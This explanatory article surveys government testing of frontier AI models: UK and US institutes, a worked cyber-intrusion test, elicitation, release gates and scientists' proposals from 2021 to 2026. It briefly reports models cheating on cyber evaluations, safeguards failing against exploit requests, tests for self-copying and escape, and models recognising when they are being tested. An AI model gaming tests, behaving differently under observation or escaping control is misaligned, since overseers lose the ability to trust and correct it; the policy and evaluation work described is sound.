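# Government testing of AI models in rival plans for advanced AI: treaty verification, release control, threat assessment and public reassurance

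## What government testing of AI models involves and the jobs proposed for it

Government testing of AI models means that a state's own specialists measure what a model can do and how well its protections against misuse hold up. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Today these are large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can write software, operate computers and work through long tasks with little supervision. Private companies build them and test them first, but since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test the same models. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The US centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026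 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

A state that wants to test AI models needs staff, computing power, access to the models and legal standing, which together are its government technical evaluation capacity. People with opposed plans for AI call for some of this capacity, though not always the same amount. They include those who want to halt AI and those who want their own country to win a race for it. Some plans call for an institute, a standing body with a budget. Others call only for the function, which any office with competent staff could perform. A plan may also call only for expertise, meaning officials who can read a test report and judge whether it is any good.

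### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to release a newly trained model in a month. A testing institute has the model try to break into a simulated company network ten times, starting from scratch each time, and it takes over the whole network in six attempts. The model is invented, but the test resembles a real one. UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 machines in which getting from a first foothold to full control takes 32 steps. In May 2026 the UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a late version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, completed 6 of 10 attempts.

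The institute first needs access to the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Many frontier models stay on the company's servers, so the institute and the company sign an access agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. They cover tests before and after release and allow for work in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

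UK AISI set out a longer list of requests in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. It wanted a "helpful only" version of each model, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the ability to train the model further on particular tasks. It also wanted regular talks with the company's own testers and guarantees that the company would not log the institute's questions. A developer that has the questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's next score then means very little.

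Testers choose tasks by starting from a way someone could cause harm. In the invented case, the worry is a criminal who already has a foothold in a firm's network, so the model's task is to get from there to full control. Narrower hacking tests use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target system. Biological and chemical risks are harder to test because nobody can safely carry out the harmful task itself, so testers use substitutes, such as question sets that they grade against experts' marking schemes. They can also run a human uplift study, which compares people using the model with people who have only, say, an internet search.

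*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to write down what they are measuring before they start. The network comprises nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI went further in 2024 by designing its experiments and outlining its report before it received the model, since a company about to release a product leaves little time for testing. AISI described three tiers of effort. Automated tests, with checking and reporting, take one to two weeks. If they reveal something worrying, specialists spend another week or two probing by hand, and a large jump in capability can justify several weeks of expert work.

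Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model given only a bare instruction may refuse, misread the task or stop early, and so score too low. Testers rewrite the prompts, give the model a command line and other tools, or let it produce several answers and keep the best. They may also use a scaffold, a program that feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. The UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

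A model's score also depends on how many tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, testers let it use. In the UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the cap on The Last Ones was 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap. A patient attacker with more money might therefore do better than the six in ten measured under that cap. Elicitation can also push a score too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later grade. UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and grading.

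Scoring an intrusion is fairly easy, because the model either reaches the last step or doesn't. Someone still has to check how it got there, since UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Open-ended answers need a grader, often another language model, and human experts have to check its marks. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a standard 95% confidence interval around six successes in ten would run from roughly 31% to 83%.

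Testers therefore count partial progress as well. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. A count of completions alone would not show how close a model is to the next level, so anyone who wants advance warning also needs the step count.

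A score also needs a baseline for comparison. One baseline is human performance. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones. For its narrower hacking tasks, it timed real experts on over a third and relied on estimates for the rest. Another baseline is the performance of older models, which changes quickly. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps against 16 for the next best model. By late July four publicly released models had finished it, the best of them in 6 and 7 attempts out of 10. The invented model's score of six would have doubled the record in April, but by late July released models had already matched and passed it.

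The tests described so far measure capability, often with the model's protections switched off. A safeguard test measures how well those protections work when they are on. Testers pose as misusers and try to get round the model's refusals and any filters the company has placed around it. This took little ingenuity in the Kimi K3 test, where the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Capability and safeguard results need to be read together, because a model that completes six in ten intrusions with safeguards off poses a different problem if the released version helps no one who tries to misuse it than if it helps anyone who asks.

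The last step is the report, which the developer needs in time to fix problems if the testing is pre-deployment (before release). A careful report also states what the test left out. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network, no penalty for tripping alarms, and a path to the end that its designers built in deliberately. The joint Kimi K3 assessment therefore limits its claim to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. A result of six in ten supports the same claim about the invented model, with more confidence that the model can succeed again, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a bank.

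### Four jobs for the result, and measurement alone

Up to this point, the work is much the same whoever ordered it. The jobs differ in who receives the report and what the recipient must then do.

A release gate is a rule that a company may not release a model until test results satisfy a public authority. Someone has to set the passing mark in advance. In 2024 UK AISI hoped to do part of this by defining which results would put a model over a danger threshold, though it also thought the science was too young to certify any model as safe. Suppose the rule bars a model that completes more than half its attempts, unless its safeguards pass a further test. If the model completes six in ten, the company has to strengthen the safeguards until they pass before it can release the model. If the model completes five in ten, the company can release it without the further test. Governments can also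 test models before release without a gate. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 aim at "voluntary product improvements", and under terms like those, a company whose model completes six in ten decides for itself what to do.

Treaty verification means checking that the parties to an international agreement on AI keep to it. The test result goes to inspectors and other governments, who have good reason to doubt a test that the accused state ran on its own model and would want to repeat it or at least watch. How they interpret the score depends on what the treaty limits. If it bans models that can take over a network unaided, six completions would be a clear breach and would lead to a demand for an explanation or an inspection. Under a treaty that caps the computing power used in training, the same score would be indirect evidence, perhaps that a party had trained a larger model than it declared.

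Threat assessment measures what rivals, criminals or a country's own models could do to national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explicitly gives the US centre this job. The centre is to lead evaluations of American and adversary systems and to check the foreign ones for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave. Security agencies and ministers receive the results. They would ask who else has a model that scores six in ten, and how long it will take criminals to get one. Then they might warn hospitals to patch their systems, or revise their estimate of a rival's progress. The release can still go ahead on schedule, and the public may never see the score.

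To reassure the public, government testing has to be visible and give citizens well-founded grounds to believe that someone independent has checked the models. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), compares this to car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars with dummies inside and share the data with the public. Britain has published an overview of two years of tests, which the AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". A score of six in ten is not reassuring on its own. Readers would also need to know how the safeguards held and what the simulated network lacked, and have some reason to trust that neither the company nor a minister had edited the report. Burke reported that the US centre had stopped publishing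 its research by November 2026.

An institute can also measure models without tying the results to any decision, and give them to whoever wants them, typically engineers, researchers and buyers. Much of NIST's ordinary work is of this kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, introduces voluntary draft guidance for evaluators. In July the agency launched a programme that grades models on test data their developers have not seen, as the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*. In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on another draft; "SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI. Under this option, the institute records a score of six in ten in a table beside last year's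 scores, with the method attached. Someone else may later use the table to block a sale or reassure a parliament, but the institute has no part in that.

### Who asks for testing capacity

Five groups come up repeatedly. Halt advocates publish plans to stop AI development, usually by treaty, before it reaches superintelligence, by which they mean AI far beyond human ability. Frontier companies build the models, and at least one, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. National-security strategists write race plans, in which one country or coalition keeps the lead in advanced AI. Consensus scientists sign joint policy statements with colleagues from other countries and schools of thought. Diffusion authors think the main task is to spread AI through the economy and use it safely, and they care less about controlling the frontier.

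### Names and dates

- UK AISI: founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute; the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025.
- US AISI: the American AI Safety Institute, within NIST, until June 2025.
- CAISI: the same US centre from June 2025 to autumn 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
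- CAISSI: the same US centre since autumn 2026. The new name fits an executive order that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes.
- International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes; in use under the new name by February 2026.

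## Why governments began testing AI models, 2021 to 2023

The British and American testing institutes date from November 2023, but the argument for them is older. In August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that states should build their own means of measuring what AI systems can do and how they affect people.

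### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark's main complaint was that governments kept finding out about AI developments too late. Facial recognition and deepfakes had spread before officials had any systematic way to examine them, even though researchers had been working on the underlying techniques for well over a decade. Governments usually learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and too ad hoc. They wanted governments to have regular figures on AI, similar to the inflation figures used to manage the economy.

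They also worried about what would happen if the state didn't supply the figures. They predicted that companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests, and that policymakers would fall further behind the industry, be surprised by some release, and pass hurried and imprecise laws. If the government did the work itself, it would also have staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments.

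NIST had already done something like this with facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project, Gender Shades, found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to have such results continuously instead of from occasional audits, along with statistics on research activity, computing power and cases of harm. If published work on AI for hacking rose sharply, for example, a government might decide to spend more on cyberdefence.

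Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure AI, but their plan did not require a testing institute. The smallest version was extra money for teams in existing agencies, and the most ambitious was a new department. They warned that a new measurement body could easily end up producing information that no policymaker needed.

In a footnote, they limited governments to the access an ordinary customer could get and ruled out privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. Under that rule, officials could test a model only once it was on sale. They listed many uses for the results, including early warnings, product rankings and checks that systems already in use obeyed the law, but they did not propose a veto over releases.

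### What campaigners and companies asked for in spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since drawn more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also called for new regulators, a way to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and a system of auditing and certification. It proposed that "independent outside experts" do the auditing, and did not ask any government to test a model itself.

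The campaigners gave some of the detail three weeks later in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Accredited third-party auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose models before deployment. National AI agencies would decide which systems to oversee, demand impact assessments and act on the risks they found. Outside auditors would do the testing under this form of release control, but the agencies would have needed enough expertise to judge an audit, and perhaps to carry out some of their own.

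On 20 April, Anthropic published a much smaller request, asking Congress to raise NIST's AI funding by $15 million. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) presents the increase as a simpler, "shovel ready" idea that had received less attention than new agencies or a pause. The accompanying memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), calculates that 22 more posts would double NIST's AI staff, which means the agency had only about two dozen people on this work. The money would partly fund a voluntary testbed, modelled on NIST's facial recognition tests, where developers could catch problems before release and compare their models with others. The memo cites Whittlestone and Clark on how far governments had fallen behind, so their 2021 argument reached Congress through the company where Clark worked.

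OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went much further before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed requiring models to pass tests before deployment, including tests of whether they can copy themselves and escape onto outside computers, and requiring audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

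That is a full release gate, but Altman described it in weaker terms elsewhere. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him telling senators that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) suggested "licensing or registration", and with registration alone the state might learn only that a model exists. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time. On that account, OpenAI would not have needed a licence for anything it was then selling. Two years later he warned senators that ill-considered rules could slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025).

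The other two witnesses disagreed about how to regulate AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, and a monitoring agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, and wanted companies to disclose how their models were trained and how they performed. She doubted that the country should wait for a new agency when existing regulators had authority in their own fields. Senator Christopher Coons objected that those regulators were short of money and powers.

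By the end of May the campaigners, OpenAI, Anthropic and Marcus all wanted someone other than the developer to examine powerful models, but they had not clearly agreed that governments should do the testing. Only Anthropic explicitly asked for more government staff to measure models. Altman wanted an agency but didn't say whether its own employees would run the tests, and the campaigners left most of the testing to auditors. The four also disagreed about what should follow a bad result. Anthropic's testbed was voluntary, while the others wanted a public authority that could keep a product off the market. Some scientists also began proposing licences that year.

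Their reasons differed more than their requests. The campaigners thought competition was making laboratories reckless, and they wanted to slow development until regulation could catch up. Altman wanted safety rules that would leave people free to use the technology and keep the United States in the lead. Anthropic argued that regulating something well requires being able to measure it, and it also expected tests to raise public confidence and help American industry compete. Someone could hold Anthropic's view and want extensive government testing without wanting any pause in development.

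### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

The British government announced its Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. The taskforce researched AI safety, looked for uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. Leading companies promised it priority access to their systems, which was more access than Whittlestone and Clark had wanted.

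On 26 October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that only developers were testing the safety of AI, and that they had an incentive to compete to build the best models fastest. He concluded that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". Two years earlier, Whittlestone and Clark had warned that industry might capture the standards for assessing AI and "mark their own work". Sunak also said that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that only states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe.

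His claim that nobody else was testing was too strong. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to probe GPT-4 before its release, according to Altman's written testimony, and a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had done preliminary tests of whether the model could act autonomously. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, acknowledges that a few private organisations did evaluate the most advanced systems, but most of the work took place inside the companies and no outsider could verify the results. The lack of outside verification is still a good reason for a state to run its own tests.

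Sunak also used the institute to argue against early legislation. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and presented testing as the way to learn. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view of human ignorance "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His objection is strongest for known harms such as bias, which researchers had already measured, and weaker for the capabilities of models that did not exist yet.

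The institute opened on 2 November, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in her foreword to the founding document that ChatGPT had been "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She said the institute's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. This is similar to the 2021 complaint that governments keep finding out too late. Its staff would evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Early tests were to cover misuse by criminals and other attackers, harm to society, weak safeguards, and signs that people might lose control of a system.

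The government gave the institute no power to compel anyone, so it could test only what companies voluntarily gave it access to. It was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The summit produced a wider agreement on testing. Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a deal between "like-minded governments" and companies to work together on testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China had signed the summit's declaration on the risks of AI but is not on the testing list. This agreement was also voluntary, as Bracknell News reported, although Sunak expected that "binding requirements" would probably have to follow.

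The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the AI Safety Institute could show that it still needed the money. It also promised the institute priority access to public supercomputers. About eight months after the taskforce began work, the institute had 23 technical researchers, aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before release.

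### The American institute

President Joe Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, three days before the British launch. It called for standardised evaluations, and for institutions and other mechanisms to test systems "before they are put to use". It also directed the government to recruit and train more AI professionals. NIST had to produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, help provide testing environments and write guidelines for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

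Two days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that it would set up US AISI within NIST to support this work. The institute would take the lead on evaluating the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to run tests, and work with the British institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo justified the plan by citing NIST's "long history of developing standards" for the common good. She did not argue against letting companies assess their own models, and the plan relied on outside expertise, including partners in industry.

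The announcement set no budget or staffing level and gave the new institute no legal powers, such as the power to demand a model or delay a release. The executive order did bring reporting requirements, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* mentions alongside voluntary measures. Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that it had staffed the institute and assembled a consortium of about 280 members. An executive order is weaker than a statute because a later president can withdraw it. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now marks Biden's order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy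 Development and Use*.

### Were the institutes founded for safety alone?

The British government expected AI safety work to bring economic benefits and wanted it to reassure the public. In the founding document of its AI Safety Institute, it wrote that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption", and that a global research hub would deepen the country's stake in a strategically important technology. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised jobs and investment in his October 2023 speech. In the launch announcement, the government said it wanted to "cement" Britain's position as a world leader in AI safety. Sunak also wanted the public to have "peace of mind", and the founding document gives governments a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations".

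Still, the government did not ask the institute's testers to promote the industry. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the technology department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Ministers hoped safety work would bring growth, but the institute's staff did not need to consider growth to do their jobs.

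The American aims were similarly mixed. The first of Biden's eight principles was safety, and the second was to promote innovation and competition so that the United States could lead in AI. Raimondo presented the institute as part of an effort to make the country a global leader on "innovative, safe, and responsible AI". National security was also in the founding texts. Biden named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as pressing risks, and the British institute was to draw on defence specialists. But neither government gave its institute the specific job of testing rival countries' models.

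## Scientists' proposals to make release depend on government tests, 2023 to 2026

Neither new institute could stop a company from releasing a model. Some researchers thought a public authority should have that power, and they had started designing such a system months before the institutes opened. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) contained the fullest early design. Its 24 authors included Jess Whittlestone, co-author of the 2021 monitoring proposal, and several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

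The scientists had three reasons for wanting checks before release. Dangerous abilities can appear during training without the developer expecting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably keep people from misusing it. Copies of a model also spread, as they did when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023 and users posted them online within a week.

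The strongest measure Anderljung and colleagues proposed was licensing. A company would have to show that it met a set of safety standards before it could deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps before it could develop one. They thought this could be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023, so they wanted governments to begin with standards, reporting duties and expert staff, and to add licences if models came to threaten public safety on a large scale. They took no position on which agency should do this work.

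### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) went further in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in final form in May 2024. The 25 authors included several Chinese professors and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They wanted developers to demonstrate that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, and rejected the idea that a powerful model is "safe unless proven unsafe". This was because a test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a model that doesn't do it in the test may still do it in a slightly different setting or with better tools.

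The developer would do this in a safety case, a kind of structured argument that companies already make in aviation, medical devices and defence software. It identifies the hazards, describes what the company has done about them, and gives evidence that the system will not cross certain red lines. Its claims must be specific enough for someone to prove them false. The developer of the invented model that took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts might claim, for example, that criminals could not get the released version to do the same. The developer would then have to show that the model refuses such requests, that filters catch any it fails to refuse, and that nobody can steal the weights and remove both safeguards. Testers could try to disprove each of those claims separately.

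Bengio and colleagues also doubted that governments could quickly build the "immense expertise" that reliable testing needs, and developers know their own systems best. Governments would still set the limits, hire experts and auditors to examine each safety case, run independent evaluations, and hold developers liable if their claims later proved false. A state needs fewer testers to check a company's evidence than to produce all of it, but some of them must be very good.

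The authors wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, restrict the systems' autonomy in key social roles, halt their development and deployment if worrying capabilities appeared, and require security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. The strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress could then support the same law, because those who expect slow progress would expect the strict requirements to stay unused.

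All this would need "far greater funding and talent" than almost any current plan provided. The paper's main text gives no figures and does not compare the US institute's budget with the drug regulator's, although the comparison would help its case. Members of Congress were then considering at most $10 million for the institute, according to the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024). The US Food and Drug Administration spends several billion dollars a year, but it also oversees food, medical devices and thousands of products already on sale, so Britain's AI institute is a fairer comparison. It started with more than ten times the American sum, as the think tank IAPS pointed out in *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*.

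### What scientists from China and the West have signed

In October 2023 Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the first statement in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross red lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. In the Chinese version, which is firmer, developers *must* prove this to regulators to obtain their approval, a requirement that is only implicit in the English.

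At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists set out five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly seek power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of this. Developers would again have to show that their systems would not cross these lines. The signatories also proposed that states lose access to global markets unless an international audit found their rules up to standard. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind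 TikTok.

That September, in Venice, the group adopted the idea of a safety case. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed requiring developers of models above a capability threshold to submit a "high-confidence" safety case before deployment. The signatories set a higher standard than Bengio and colleagues had, asking for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. They were more cautious about who would give permission, writing only that states "could require" independent experts to approve the case. They also urged states to give the existing AI safety institutes enough resources. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group repeated the call for mandatory evaluations and for monitoring before and after release.

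The London statement of April 2026 is the narrowest and most practical. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item, includes the full text. The scientists expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds together, and models that reached a threshold would face testing and delayed release under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they wanted authorities to get early access to potentially dangerous systems. In both fields, the statement calls on leading AI countries to build their own capacity to evaluate models, but again does not specify which institutions should do the evaluating.

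Scientists from both sides have agreed since 2023 that developers of the most dangerous models should face checks before release, but the regulator's role has shrunk. The first statement required developers to satisfy a regulator, while under the London plan developers help set the thresholds and the stated consequence is a delay.

The scientists also signed as individuals, and their governments have not agreed on a common condition for release. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University explains part of the difficulty. Beijing thinks an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models serves those companies, and Washington is little reassured by an open safety pledge that no outsider can verify. Dong still proposes rigorous evaluation before release, on the Cold War principle of "trust, but verify". The two governments could agree to this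 and still disagree about whose tests to accept.

Many of the same people have also worked on documents that don't propose making release depend on tests. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a synthesis of research proposals. Euronews (2025) reported that companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended the meeting behind it, along with representatives from the United States and China. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang all sat on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors describe it as "not a policy document". They want better hacking tests, studies of how much a model helps an attacker, and secure access for independent testers, all of which would be needed by a regulator or an institute that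 only measures. They add that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), stays further from policy. It synthesises research and does not represent any government's views. Bengio and Alondra Nelson said at a panel that a layer was missing between scientific evidence and legislation, and proposed that scientists set out possible courses of action without dictating a choice, according to Digital Watch's summary, *AI Safety at the Global Level*. Some of the report's evidence suggests that it would be harder to make release depend on tests, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Despite the report's distance from policy, the United States declined to back it, though Britain,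 China and the European Union did, according to the newsletter article *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026).

### How a gate would work, step by step

A regulator first has to decide which models must pass tests before release. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power, because a company knows that amount in advance. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and better algorithms or data can produce the same abilities with less of it. A threshold based on capability is more closely tied to danger, but nobody knows whether a model has crossed it until someone tests the model. To address this, the Venice signatories proposed limited testing below an early-warning threshold and much more demanding checks above it.

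Under the 2023 proposals, the regulator should already know the model quite well by the time the developer submits its safety case. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to register key information about frontier systems and give outside auditors access from the start of development. Auditors would be able to work on site, examine the model's internal workings and train it further.

Outside testers would then try to disprove the developer's claims. Anderljung and colleagues wanted these testers to have experience in drawing out what new models can do, realistic access to the models, and enough money and time, because a shallow audit can falsely reassure people. The testers could come from private firms or government agencies, and would publish their results or send them to the regulator.

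The decision need not be a plain yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four outcomes:

- If severe harm looks extremely unlikely even after later improvements to the model, the company can release it without special restrictions.
- If the assessment is inconclusive, the company can release it but has to watch closely for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months, and keep the weights from high-risk parties.
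- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the company has to add protections, such as checking customers' identities or prohibiting certain applications.
- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the company has to keep the model back, guard it against theft and consider deleting it.

The hypothetical model that succeeded six times out of ten would probably fall under the third outcome if its safeguards held, and under the fourth if they failed.

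A company whose model fails a test will want to appeal. Neither Bengio and colleagues nor the signatories of the Dialogues' 2023, 2024 and London statements described how it could do so, and the usual methods of appeal would work poorly. The company would want to see the tasks its model had passed or failed, but testers have to keep them secret. A judge would also need technical advice from someone who had worked for neither the regulator nor the company, and few such people exist. It might work to have a second team repeat the test with new tasks while the model stays off the market.

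The developer keeps monitoring a model after release, because people find new ways to use it and new techniques can make it more capable. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies to repeat the risk assessment when significant new information appeared. The Venice signatories suggested automated checks that the assumptions in a safety case still hold, with the power to shut a model down if someone uses it outside the agreed limits. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. On those figures, a release requirement that covers only closed models might hold a dangerous ability back for less than a year.

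### Why drug approval is only a partial model

Anderljung and colleagues compared a deployment licence to the approval of medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. But a drug trial has advantages that an AI test lacks. The company tests a fixed compound, at a stated dose, on people with a particular illness, and compares them with similar people who did not get the drug. The harm it is looking for happens to the patients in the trial.

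Unlike a drug, a frontier model has no single use and no fixed dose. The same system may help one customer write a school essay and another attack a hospital, whose patients never agreed to take part in a trial. Criminals and terrorists, whose behaviour matters most, do not enrol in trials. Some of the worst harms would be so rare and so large that a regulator could not wait to count them. Bengio and colleagues also warned in 2023 that advanced AI systems might behave differently because they are being tested, which a pill does not do.

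Testers can borrow some of the method of clinical trials. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a capability is dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. A human uplift study measures something like this, and the people who don't get the model serve as the placebo group. The analogy is closer when the users themselves are at risk. For effects on mental health, contributors to the 2026 Singapore document recommended real-world trials and a gradual rollout, "as in clinical trials".

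For hacking and weapons, the safety cases that Bengio and colleagues took from aviation and defence are a better fit. An aircraft maker can argue that a design is safe without crashing passenger planes, using the design itself, tests of the parts and the record of earlier aircraft. AI developers have far less evidence of this kind. Their systems change quickly, and Bengio and colleagues themselves described the inner workings of large models as opaque.

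### Objections and replies

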